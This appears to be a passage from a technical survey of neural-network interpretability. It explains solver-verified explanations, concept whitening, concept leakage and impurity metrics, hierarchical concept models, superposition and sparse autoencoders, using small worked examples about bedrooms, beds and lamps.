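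One prediction can have several such explanations. Suppose a network outputs 1 if 2a + b + c is at least 2, where each input is 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), fixing a = 1 is enough to guarantee the output, since the sum is then at least 2 whatever b and c are. Fixing both b = 1 and c = 1 is also enough, but fixing only one of them is not. Both {a} and {b, c} are minimal, meaning that removing any value breaks the guarantee. Only {a} is a minimum explanation, which is one with the fewest values possible. Together, the two explanations give the formula a ∨ (b ∧ c), which is a DNF of the whole network. In general, though, the explanations of a single input cover only some of the cases in which the network gives that output.

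The guarantee depends on which values the free inputs can take. If b and c could also be −1, fixing a = 1 would no longer be enough, because the sum could fall to 0.

### How a solver checks an explanation

A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints, or proves that none exist. Carvalho and colleagues translate the network into equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit that records whether its output is zero. They then add the fixed input values and require the network to output a different class. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample. If it proves that no solution exists, the fixed values guarantee the prediction.

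To find a minimal explanation, the procedure starts with all the inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For the input (1, 1, 1), the order a, b, c gives these steps:

1. Free a. With b = c = 1, the sum is at least 2, so a stays free.
2. Free b as well. The solver finds the counterexample a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, so b must remain fixed.
3. Free c instead. The solver finds a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, so c must remain fixed.

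The result is {b, c}. In the reverse order, the procedure frees c and b and returns {a}. The order therefore affects which explanation the reader gets and how long it is.

Each of these checks can be very slow. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, a 2026 paper on explanations with proofs, notes that verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks. In the worst case, the known methods take exponentially longer as the network grows, since k ReLU units have 2ᵏ on/off combinations. The procedure above also needs one check per input, or 784 for a small picture of a digit. Finding a minimum explanation is harder still, because it requires searching for a set without counterexamples, and testing even one candidate is already hard. According to the same paper, minimum explanations become tractable for models built as sums of small networks that each read only a few features.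 The sparse interactions that Zhang and colleagues measured do not provide this structure, because they describe an ordinary network's scores on masked inputs.

### Scale and speed in 2025 and 2026

For networks with two layers and tens of units, Carvalho and colleagues used fewer variables and constraints to describe each unit, which cut the total time by up to 16%. For larger networks, researchers usually weaken the guarantee by letting each free input change by at most a small amount ε, instead of taking any value. Such methods include VeriX (2023) and its successor VeriX+, which saves time by testing whole groups of pixels at once.

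Features that can be freed individually can't always be freed together. For the input (1, 1, 1) above, a can be free if b and c are fixed, and b can be free if a and c are fixed, but freeing both allows a counterexample. To avoid this, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over the other classes. Suppose the lead is 1.0, and three pixels can reduce it by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The method can free any two of them together, because their limits add up to less than 1.0, but not all three. The limits can be overestimates, so the method may keep a pixel fixed even though it makes no difference, but it never wrongly frees one.

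They compared the method with VeriX+ on two networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and two for traffic signs (GTSRB). These are average explanation sizes and times:

| Network | VeriX+: features | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: features | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
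| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and found smaller explanations on three, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe its explanations as consistently smaller. Its explanations are not always minimal. For the convolutional digit network, a final run of VeriX+ reduced the average from 122 to 114 features but increased the time to 34 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe are the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

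The value of ε was 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the proof for a digit covers only images in which no free pixel changes by more than 5% of that range. The 122 pixels suffice only as long as the other 662 stay almost the same, so the explanation is small partly because ε is small.

The solver times out on much larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) examines a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units. If the solver runs out of time on a pixel, the usual procedure has to keep that pixel fixed, and the explanation grows until it covers much of the image. The paper's method sorts the pixels into three groups: those the solver proved can be free, those with a counterexample, and those it could not settle. In the paper's example, the pixels with counterexamples formed a small group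 that pointed to a recognisable change from one digit to another. This makes the result easier to read, but it does not establish how many of the unsettled pixels a minimal explanation would need.

Another approach replaces lists of fixed values with conditions that can relate several inputs to one another. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) use Craig interpolation to extract a more general condition from the solver's proof for one input. This condition is still sufficient for the same output. For the small network above, it could be 2a + b + c ≥ 2, which covers every input with output 1. This explanation is as general as possible, but it only restates what the network computes.

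The earlier version of this method never finished on networks with more than four layers. Kolárik and colleagues give the solver the on or off state of each unit for the input being explained, and can also fix some units in that state. If they do, the explanation includes the condition that these units keep their state, so it remains valid for the original network. This extended the method to networks of up to 14 layers with 50 units each, under time limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation, although some configurations still timed out on deeper networks.

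These networks are far smaller than current language models. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), exact encodings scale only to small and medium-sized networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses similar checks to find circuits with proven properties, also reports that its method is restricted mainly by the limits of verification on state-of-the-art models.

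### What each proof covers

The bedroom scores from the first example show how the two guarantees differ. Suppose the network outputs "bedroom" when the score is above 0.8, and each variable is either visible or masked. The bed alone scores 1, so {bed} is an abductive explanation, and the lamp does not affect the decision. Raising the threshold to 2 changes the explanation to {bed, lamp}. The interaction effects are 1, 0.5 and 1.5 in both cases because they describe the score, not the decision.

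The two proofs also apply to different inputs. Universal matching covers the 2ⁿ masked versions of one photograph, but not a photograph in which a lamp is half hidden or moved to the left. An abductive proof for images covers every picture in a continuous range of brightness values, but in practice this range usually contains only slight variations of the original. Within that range, the explanation has 100% fidelity by definition, but the proof does not show which hidden units produced the decision.

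Neither proof makes an explanation meaningful to people. The 122 pixels may be scattered across the image with no visible pattern. Kolárik and colleagues' formulas can take up megabytes, so the researchers use another program to turn them into pictures that show, for instance, how much each pixel of a digit could darken without changing the answer. Zhang and colleagues say that the interactions in a language model resemble phrases but may not match human intuition.

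Both kinds of explanation are easier to read when the inputs are concepts. For a photograph with a bed, a lamp and no stove, the abductive explanation of the room rule is bed ∧ ¬stove, because the lamp's value does not change the prediction. The label predictor of a concept bottleneck model has few inputs and may be small enough for an exact solver to prove that this explanation holds for all possible concept values. But the proof would take the concept values as given, so it would remain valid even if the stove unit actually detected tiles.

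## Aligning one layer with chosen concepts

The information a concept unit carries depends on how the network is trained, so several methods shape one hidden layer during training to give each chosen concept its own unit. The best-known is concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*.

### The disentanglement constraint

Rudin and colleagues write the goal as a constraint on a concept c, a unit n and the layer l that contains it:

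Signal(c, n) = Signal(c, l)

The left side is the signal of the concept that passes through the unit, and the right side is the signal in the whole layer.

Rudin and colleagues give no formula for the signal, and what the equation requires depends on that formula. If the signal measures how well a classifier could detect lamps from the unit or from the layer, the equation holds whenever the lamp unit alone allows the best possible detection, even if the bed unit carries the same information. But they write alongside the equation that the signal passes only through the one unit, which rules out such duplication. Concepts that occur together, such as beds and lamps, cannot strictly meet this requirement, so a fair test has to allow as much overlap between units as the concepts themselves have.

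Training every concept unit to predict its concept correctly is not enough to meet the constraint, because a unit can give the right answer and still carry other information. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) constructed an extreme case with five concepts. Each unit's value was between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was true, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was false. They divided both ranges into 16 narrow bands, one for each combination of the other four concepts. Rounding a unit's value gives the correct answer for its own concept, but the exact value also identifies the other four.

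Rudin and colleagues also warn that a lamp classifier may be the wrong goal. The network might need only a lamp's light and not its body, in which case forcing it to recognise lamps could lower its accuracy. They would rather have whatever lamp information the network uses travel along one path.

### How concept whitening works

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and scale each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. As *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) points out, this doesn't remove correlations between units. Concept whitening replaces one such layer with a module that also removes the correlations, then rotates the axes towards the chosen concepts.

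For an activation vector z, the whitening step computes

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Here μ is the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), infinitely many matrices W meet this condition, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. Concept whitening uses this freedom to choose a rotation Q whose columns q₁, q₂, … are the new axes. It maximises

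Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀψ(z) over the examples of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I.

The condition on the right keeps the axes perpendicular and of length 1. The module's output is Qᵀψ(z).

For an example in two dimensions, suppose two units have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A standard choice of W, known as ZCA whitening, then multiplies each unit by 1.49 and subtracts 0.75 times the other. With invented averages for the bed and lamp examples, the two steps give:

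| | Original activations | After whitening | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bed example | (1.4, 1.0) | (1.34, 0.45) | (1.41, 0) |
| Average lamp example | (0.2, 1.0) | (−0.45, 1.34) | (0, 1.41) |

Before whitening, the two averages are 43 degrees apart, measured from the origin. Whitening increases the angle to 90 degrees, and a rotation of 18 degrees then places each average exactly on its own axis. With other averages, the concepts may not be perpendicular after whitening, and the rotation can then only align them with the axes as closely as possible.

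Training alternates between teaching the network to predict its labels with Q fixed and, after every 20 batches, updating Q using the concept examples. These examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main photographs don't need concept labels, as they would in a concept bottleneck model. When choosing the rotation, the method reduces each convolutional unit's map to one number.

### Accuracy and separation in the 2020 experiments

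Chen and colleagues started from four trained scene classifiers for the Places365 dataset. In each run, they replaced one normalisation layer and trained for one more pass through the data. The concepts were three randomly chosen object types from the MS COCO dataset, with each object cropped from its photograph. The results are averages over five runs and over the different layers they replaced, in per cent:

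| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

The differences in accuracy are small in both directions. Raising the number of concepts from three to nine in ResNet18 lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But the layer that Chen and colleagues studied most closely has 512 axes, so even nine concepts would leave 98% of them unnamed. Whitening and rotation are reversible and discard no information, so a large drop in accuracy would have been surprising.

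To measure separation, they compared the directions of activation vectors for seven concepts in the 16th layer of ResNet18. They divided the average similarity between examples of different concepts by the similarity between examples of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in the ordinary network and 0.35 with concept whitening. A third network, with an ordinary layer and an extra training objective to classify the concepts correctly, still had a ratio of 0.85, which supports the argument that predicting concepts well does not separate them. However, the comparison favours whitening, because whitening spreads out the directions by construction.

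Chen and colleagues also checked whether images of a concept rank higher on its axis than images of other concepts. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a random example ranks above a random non-example, where 0.5 is chance. In the 16th layer, the AUC was 0.99 for airplanes, 0.97 for people and 0.91 for beds. In the 2nd layer, it was 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69, respectively.

The images that rank highest on each axis explain the lower figures. In the 2nd layer, the "airplane" axis picks out white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis picks out warm colours. A photograph of a blue bed ranks higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis in early layers, and the order reverses in deeper ones. This helps show how the network builds up a concept, but a formula that labelled the early axis "airplane" would mislead readers. The finding also depends on how the method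 reduces each map to one number. When Chen and colleagues used the maximum, the early bed axis picked out boundaries between colours instead.

### Later applications

Concept whitening has mostly been used for image recognition. Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, applied it to crystals, which their network represents as graphs of atoms. The task was to classify 33,520 crystal structures by which of three ways their layers are stacked, using three angles between atoms as concepts. The network reached 84.94% accuracy with concept whitening and 85.58% with batch normalisation.

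The authors emphasise that whitening made the network more stable. When they gave the concept objective a weight of only 0.0001, the batch-normalised network fell to about 68%, while the whitened one stayed above 80%. However, an objective this weak should barely affect training, and the same batch-normalised design had reached 85.58% in the main comparison. The drop may therefore reflect an unlucky training run more than an advantage of whitening.

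In a second task, predicting magnetic order, the concepts were nine physical quantities. The network's activations accounted for about 60% of the variance in the electron counts and 40–50% in the magnetic coupling strengths, so the alignment was partial at best. For the stacking task, Joseph and colleagues define their alignment score by how strongly any axis tracks a concept, so a good score doesn't show that the concept is on its assigned axis.

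### Uncorrelated axes can still share information

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested whether whitening prevents leakage. Their network predicted whether a handwritten digit was less than 4. They aligned two axes with the concepts "is 1" and "is 2", and left the others free to represent "is 3". The result passed all three purity checks from the original work, including the one for absence of correlation, but a classifier could still predict any of the three concepts from any of the axes they examined.

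They give two reasons. First, the purity checks use one number per map, while the rest of the network receives the whole map, which can contain information about other concepts. Second, two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, because correlation measures only linear relationships.

Beds and lamps illustrate the second reason. Suppose a layer already has a perfect bed unit and a perfect lamp unit, which output 1 if the object is present and −1 if not. Among 100 photographs, 45 show both objects, 45 show neither, 5 show only a bed and 5 only a lamp. The correlation is again 0.8, so the same whitening matrix applies, and the best rotation leaves the axes where they are:

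| Photographs | Bed axis | Lamp axis |
|---|---|---|
| 45 with both | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 with only a bed | 2.24 | −2.24 |
| 5 with only a lamp | −2.24 | 2.24 |
| 45 with neither | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Whitening has made the two axes uncorrelated, but it has also mixed two ideal concept units, so the lamp axis no longer measures only lamps. A lamp beside a bed gets 0.75, and a lamp in a room without a bed gets three times as much. The axis now measures something closer to how unexpected the lamp's presence or absence is, given whether there is a bed. Its sign still shows correctly whether there is a lamp, but its size also depends on whether there is a bed.

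A different rotation or a larger layer wouldn't solve this. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.8, two uncorrelated axes can have an average correlation of at most 0.89 with their own concepts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strong a requirement for concepts such as airplanes and sky. They suggest grouping related units and removing correlations only between the groups.

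In *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) keep some relations between concepts by arranging them in a tree. Images of a general class should also activate the axes of its subclasses, and an additional objective keeps classes with the same parent closer together than more distantly related classes. They report better separation with no loss of accuracy on 9,173 images of 21 agricultural classes. The tree suits apples and apple varieties, but not beds and lamps, since neither is a kind of the other.

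### Measuring impurity when concepts are related

To allow for the natural overlap between concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare each learned concept with its true label. They train a small network to predict concept j from the learned values of concept i and record the AUC, then do the same with the true labels of concept i. The oracle impurity score combines the differences for all pairs of k concepts:

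impurity = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences)

A score of 0 means that the learned values predict the other concepts exactly as well as the true labels do, and 1 is the maximum. In the bed and lamp example, the true lamp label predicts the bed with an AUC of 0.9, but the whitened lamp axis predicts it perfectly. The same is true when predicting the lamp from the bed, so both differences are 0.1 and the score is 0.14. For the five concepts with hidden bands, the score was 0.23, compared with 0.05 for values without the bands. The two versions scored almost the same on several established disentanglement measures.

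On generated datasets, including pictures of simple shapes, concept bottleneck models had the lowest impurity. Concept whitening was about as impure as methods that used no concept labels, or more so. This is the strongest evidence against reading a whitened axis as a pure concept, although the tests did not include natural photographs. The impurity score is still used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

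Preserving the relations between concepts doesn't seem to conflict with purity. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that methods that captured these relations more robustly also had lower impurity scores on most datasets.

### The axes without names

The constraint covers only the chosen concepts, so the remaining axes can represent any other information the network uses. In a case study, Chen and colleagues trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions, with "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm wide" as concepts. To measure an axis's importance, they shuffled its values across images and recorded how much the error grew. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference, while the size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the 512 axes. The most important axis matched neither concept, so an explanation using only those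 two would have omitted it. Its top images suggest that it responds to the border of the lesion, which doctors also use for diagnosis, but the dataset had no labels for irregular borders.

Spare, unlabelled units don't reliably learn a missing concept either. Mahinpei and colleagues trained bottleneck models on artificial data with three independent concepts but labelled only two. Without a spare unit, each labelled unit predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. When they added a spare unit, it did not consistently represent the missing concept across training runs, and it sometimes carried information about the other two.

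Naming every axis would require labelled examples of every concept. Rudin and colleagues note that for a layer of 500 units, this means loading examples of 500 concepts during training, which takes a long time. They suggest using a small random subset at each step, which nobody had tried by 2021. They also propose extending the constraint to every layer, which would multiply the number of concepts.

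### Filters that learn parts without part labels

*Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes interpretable convolutional networks, which do not use concept labels. Each unit, or filter, in a late convolutional layer has its own added training objective, which compares the filter's map with a set of templates, one for each position in the map. Each template is positive around its position and negative elsewhere. Training increases the mutual information between maps and templates, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

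This makes each filter active for only one class of image, and at a single location within each image of that class, such as the head of a cat. Zhang and Zhu explain that a filter that responds in many places is more likely to detect a colour or texture than a part. The method needs the usual class labels but no labels for parts such as heads or legs.

The designer can't choose the concepts with this approach. A person still has to look at the images that activate a filter and name the part, and the name may be wrong. Tying each filter to one class also works better for parts of animals than for objects in rooms, because an object such as a bed can appear in bedrooms, hotel rooms and hospital wards. Rudin and colleagues say that the approach has not been extended to properties without a location, such as the weather or the style of a room.

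The objective also controls only what each filter responds to, so several filters can detect the same part. Zhang and Zhu report that the filters in the top layer usually represent animal heads. Each filter may be easy to name, but if information about heads is spread over several of them, the layer does not satisfy the disentanglement constraint.

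## The proposal to disentangle every layer

Aligning one layer doesn't change the rest of the network. If a reader knows what every unit in the tenth layer of a sixteen-layer classifier stands for, they still don't know how the first nine layers produced those units' values or what the last six do with them. Rudin and colleagues therefore list disentangling all the units of a network at once as an open challenge, so that people can understand and modify everything that flows through it. In 2021, they wrote that existing methods attempted at most a single layer.

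The proposal's example is a network that detects arthritis in x-rays. Doctors would want an early layer to represent the shape of a joint and a deeper one to represent bone spurs, but the methods of the time could only put both in the same layer.

### The network as a nested formula

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out that the variables inside a network typically have no interpretation. If every unit stood for a true-or-false concept, each unit would be a logical function of the concepts in the layer below.

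Suppose a unit outputs "true" when its weighted sum exceeds 1.5, and its weights are 1 for bed, 1 for lamp and −2 for stove. A bed and a lamp without a stove give 2. Adding the stove lowers the sum to 0, and all other combinations give at most 1. The unit therefore computes bed ∧ lamp ∧ ¬stove.

Units of this kind can be stacked. Here the first two feed into the third:

| Unit | Weights | Threshold | Formula |
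|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping area | bed 2, lamp 1, nightstand 1 | 2.5 | bed ∧ (lamp ∨ nightstand) |
| Cooking area | stove 1, sink 1 | 0.5 | stove ∨ sink |
| Bedroom | sleeping area 1, cooking area −1 | 0.5 | sleeping area ∧ ¬cooking area |

Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives

bedroom ↔ bed ∧ (lamp ∨ nightstand) ∧ ¬(stove ∨ sink).

This formula is the arithmetic of the units written in another notation, so nobody has to extract it from a sample of photographs. A reader can stop at any level of detail. For example, if the network rejects a photograph of a bedroom, the reader can check whether the cooking-area unit was on, find that a washbasin had triggered the sink unit, and switch that unit off to see whether the label changes.

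The example depends on units that output only true or false. Ordinary units output graded numbers, and rounding errors can add up from layer to layer, as may have happened in the psi network. A single unit also can't compute every function. For example, "exactly one of the two" needs at least one more unit, such as "bed but no lamp". People can understand that concept, but they probably wouldn't have listed it in advance.

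### Short parts and a long whole

Even if every unit is readable, the formula for the whole network can be far too long to read. A unit with ten weights of 1 and a threshold of 4.5 computes "at least five of these ten concepts". In DNF, each set of five concepts needs its own conjunction, because no other conjunction covers a photograph that contains exactly those five. The formula therefore has 252 conjunctions, and the one for "at least ten of twenty" has 184,756.

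Stacking layers multiplies these numbers. A unit that requires two such votes, each over its own ten concepts, has a DNF of 252 × 252 = 63,504 conjunctions. In nested form, the same unit is just "at least five of the first ten and at least five of the second ten". The nested form is short because it uses intermediate names and the words "at least", and expanding it into DNF removes both.

A unit is easier to describe when its weights are equal. If it has 512 inputs, each with a different weight, no short sentence describes the weighted vote it computes, even if every input has a name. The proposal therefore also needs units with few connections, which researchers have pursued separately in language models whose weights are mostly zero.

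### Missing lists, labels and names

Supervised disentanglement starts with a list of concepts, but Rudin and colleagues write that a comprehensive set would be hard to find, create or even parameterise. A network with sixteen layers of 500 units would need 8,000 concepts and, at 100 examples per concept, 800,000 labelled examples.

Most applications have no concept labels, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). Some recent methods get the labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, instead of from experts. A model can also find concepts on its own, to be named afterwards, but *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) concedes that naming them by hand doesn't scale. The method in *Digging Deeper* (2026) reduces the work by requiring labels only for the most general concepts.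 It then finds two levels of finer concepts by itself, but experts still have to look at examples to decide what each one means.

*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that standard training of residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, can learn a hierarchy of labels, with each layer refining the output of the one before. The proof assumes that every training example comes with all the labels that are true of it. The paper describes this as extremely strong supervision, and real datasets lack such complete labels.

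Even with a complete list of concepts, a designer would have to decide which layer each one belongs in. Using the same list for every layer fails because a unit in the first layer of an image network receives input from only a patch a few pixels wide and can't detect a bed. When concept whitening reserved an axis in an early layer for beds, the axis picked out warm colours instead. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* treats this as an opportunity, since such an axis can reveal a simpler concept that people could then define and build on. But naming the axis after training is no longer supervised disentanglement. Rudin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to work out the hierarchy by hand for thousands of concepts, and leave open how to automate it.

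Some concepts have no name to put on the list. In materials science, a network might use the geometric patterns in a material's structure to predict whether it blocks certain frequencies of vibration, but usually nobody has defined those patterns beforehand. Most things in photographs of everyday scenes have names, but datasets label only what is useful for a particular task. Graded properties such as age and tumour size become true-or-false concepts only once someone chooses a threshold, and representing them on a finer scale takes more units.

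### Attempts at several depths

Several later methods use general and specific concepts together, though not always in different layers. The hierarchical whitening module of Dai and colleagues keeps its whole concept tree in one layer. The two concept layers in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) both take the same features as input. In *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), the active general concepts determine which specific ones the model can use. This is the reverse of the room example, where simple concepts determine complex ones.

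Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) come closest to the original proposal in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*. They supervise an image classifier at several depths and derive the order of the concepts from a table of classes and their properties. For example, dogs, cats and tigers share "animal" and "vertebrate", while only cats and tigers also share "feline". A lattice arranges all such groups in levels, from large groups with few shared properties to single classes with many.

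To match the levels to the network, they sort the activations of each block of layers into as many clusters as there are classes, and count how many classes an average cluster contains. This number usually falls with depth. They assign each level of the lattice to the first block whose clusters contain, on average, no more classes than the level's own groups. At each chosen block, a small encoder predicts the properties for that level, and a classifier uses them to narrow down the possible classes. This automates the placement step that Rudin and colleagues had left open. Building the lattice took less than a minute for each of three datasets.

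The test accuracies, in per cent, are:

| | ImageNet100 | AwA2 (animals) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 88.27 | 90.36 | 76.63 |
| All levels after the last block | 88.36 | 88.26 | 82.41 |
| Levels at several depths | 91.88 | 92.13 | 79.47 |
| The same, with 1% of properties switched off | 60.57 | 91.51 | 51.06 |

Spreading the levels over the network helped on two datasets, but on CIFAR-100, stacking them all at the end worked better. Vemuri and colleagues also corrected properties in misclassified ImageNet100 images. Corrections at the level where the correct class had dropped out fixed more errors than corrections only at the last level.

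They interpret the last row of the table as evidence against leakage, because a model that hides label information in its concept values should be barely affected by a few missing properties. A hierarchy written by GPT-4 lost only 2.3 points on ImageNet100 in the same test. But their own model lost only 0.6 points on AwA2, which by this reasoning suggests leakage there. A drop of 31 points after losing one property in a hundred could also mean the model is fragile.

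The labels limit what the model can learn about images because they describe classes rather than individual photographs. Every picture of a stork is labelled as showing orange legs, even if the legs are under water. A network can predict these labels correctly by recognising the stork first and inferring the legs from it.

The model also leaves the network's own units unconstrained. The encoders read each block's activations, but the next block still takes the original activations as its input. Information about fur can therefore reach deeper layers without passing through the fur unit, which the disentanglement constraint forbids. The model has named concepts at several depths, but the computation between them is as opaque as before.

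Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, shape the units themselves without naming their concepts in advance. They reserve a group of units in every layer for each broad class, such as dogs, and train each layer separately. A unit trained only on dogs can't learn what separates dogs from vehicles, so it should learn differences between kinds of dog. In a three-layer module trained on the output of an existing image network, units in the first layer responded to specific objects such as eggnog. The second layer grouped chains, padlocks and necklaces, and the third responded to water in the background.

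Two language models judged whether a one-sentence description fitted each of the 20 images that activated a unit most strongly, and found that it did in about 83% of cases. However, Tang and colleagues first selected the units whose top images were most similar, so the figure is weak evidence about an average unit. Networks trained from scratch with the proposed method were much less accurate than ordinary ones on most image tasks.

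### The argument from superposition

A more basic objection is that assigning one concept to each unit may waste most of a layer's capacity. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) summarises a common view in which each concept has its own direction in the latent space, and a layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all concepts present. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that these directions can't all be perpendicular if there are more independent concepts than units. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use overlapping directions to store more concepts than they have units.

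Two units are enough to show how this works. With one concept per unit, they can store a bed and a lamp but no stove. Now give the three concepts directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for bed, (−0.5, 0.87) for lamp and (−0.5, −0.87) for stove. To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies the activations by the numbers in that concept's direction and adds up the products:

| Present | Activations | Bed score | Lamp score | Stove score |
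|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| bed, lamp | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| bed, lamp, stove | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the scores are right for seven of the eight combinations. The only failure is a room with all three objects, which the network can't distinguish from an empty one. If such rooms are rare, the network gains a third concept with almost no loss of accuracy. But neither unit has a simple name. The first, for example, is positive for beds and negative for both lamps and stoves.

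Larger layers have much more room for concepts, because a space with hundreds of dimensions contains far more nearly perpendicular directions than axes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a network with polysemantic units as a compressed approximation of a much larger one in which each unit has a single concept. If every unit were limited to one concept, the designer would then have to build the larger network or give up some of the concepts.

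This argument applies to an unconstrained network of fixed size, but training can change both conditions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites experiments with small artificial networks in which more units per layer reduced polysemanticity but required more computation. It also cites one study in which making units less specialised improved performance and another in which specialised units were associated with greater capacity, and it calls the question unsettled. Cirillo and colleagues mention a method that inserts layers of single-concept units into a trained image network while maintaining comparable performance. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) describes units that each specialise in one of 50 clusters of artificial data during training, so single-purpose units can also develop on their own when the data fall into clear groups.

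The strength of the objection therefore depends on the task. A classifier for a few kinds of room might need only a few dozen concepts per layer, which would fit in a layer of 512 units. A language model that handles millions of people, places and topics would need an enormous layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of preventing superposition during training, researchers can try to undo it afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations x of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, compute the strength fᵢ of each entry, or feature, as

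fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and rebuild the activations as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

In the two-unit example, an autoencoder with three features could recover bed, lamp and stove from units that have no clear meaning. For the photograph with a bed and a lamp, it would set the bed and lamp features to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. With a fourth feature that points along (0.5, 0.87), it could rebuild the same activations for a penalty of only λ. Training can therefore favor a combined "bed with lamp" feature, which leaves the bed feature off even though the photograph shows a bed.

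Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code. Some features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images. Strengthening a feature changed the model's output in the way the feature's name suggested, which is better evidence that the name is right than the inputs that activate the feature most strongly would be alone. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and the autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

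The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but 65% of them never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% for the autoencoder with a million features. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether it captures what the model computes. Up to about a third of the variance is unexplained, and this part may also affect the model's answers.

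Later work identified more problems. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. Tang and colleagues, who proposed the grouped units, add that a sum of directions can't capture a concept that forms a curve or needs several dimensions. The list of features also includes both "golden retriever" and "animal scenes" without showing how they are related. Cirillo and colleagues warn that the list may not contain the concept a user wants to study, which is a serious gap if the aim is to remove a particular bias.

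Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts or labels, and they can work on models that nobody would retrain just to make them readable. But each one describes a single layer without becoming part of the network. The next layer still takes the original activations as input, so the features don't form a nested formula. Some extensions link features across layers, but they too work with an approximation of the network.

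### Dividing a network by class

*Architecture disentanglement* finds the part of a trained network that each class needs. In *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020) leave the weights unchanged and, for each class, learn a number between 0 and 1 for every filter in every layer. Training rewards numbers that keep the class recognisable and penalises the activity that remains. Filters with a number above 0.5 form the sub-network for that class. A filter can belong to more than one sub-network, such as those for "panda" and "tabby cat".

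For many classes in the Places365 scene dataset, the full network's accuracy was between 40% and 70%, while the sub-networks mostly scored above 90%. This improvement is less impressive than it seems because each sub-network learned only from images of its own class, and one that assigned every image to that class would also score well on it.

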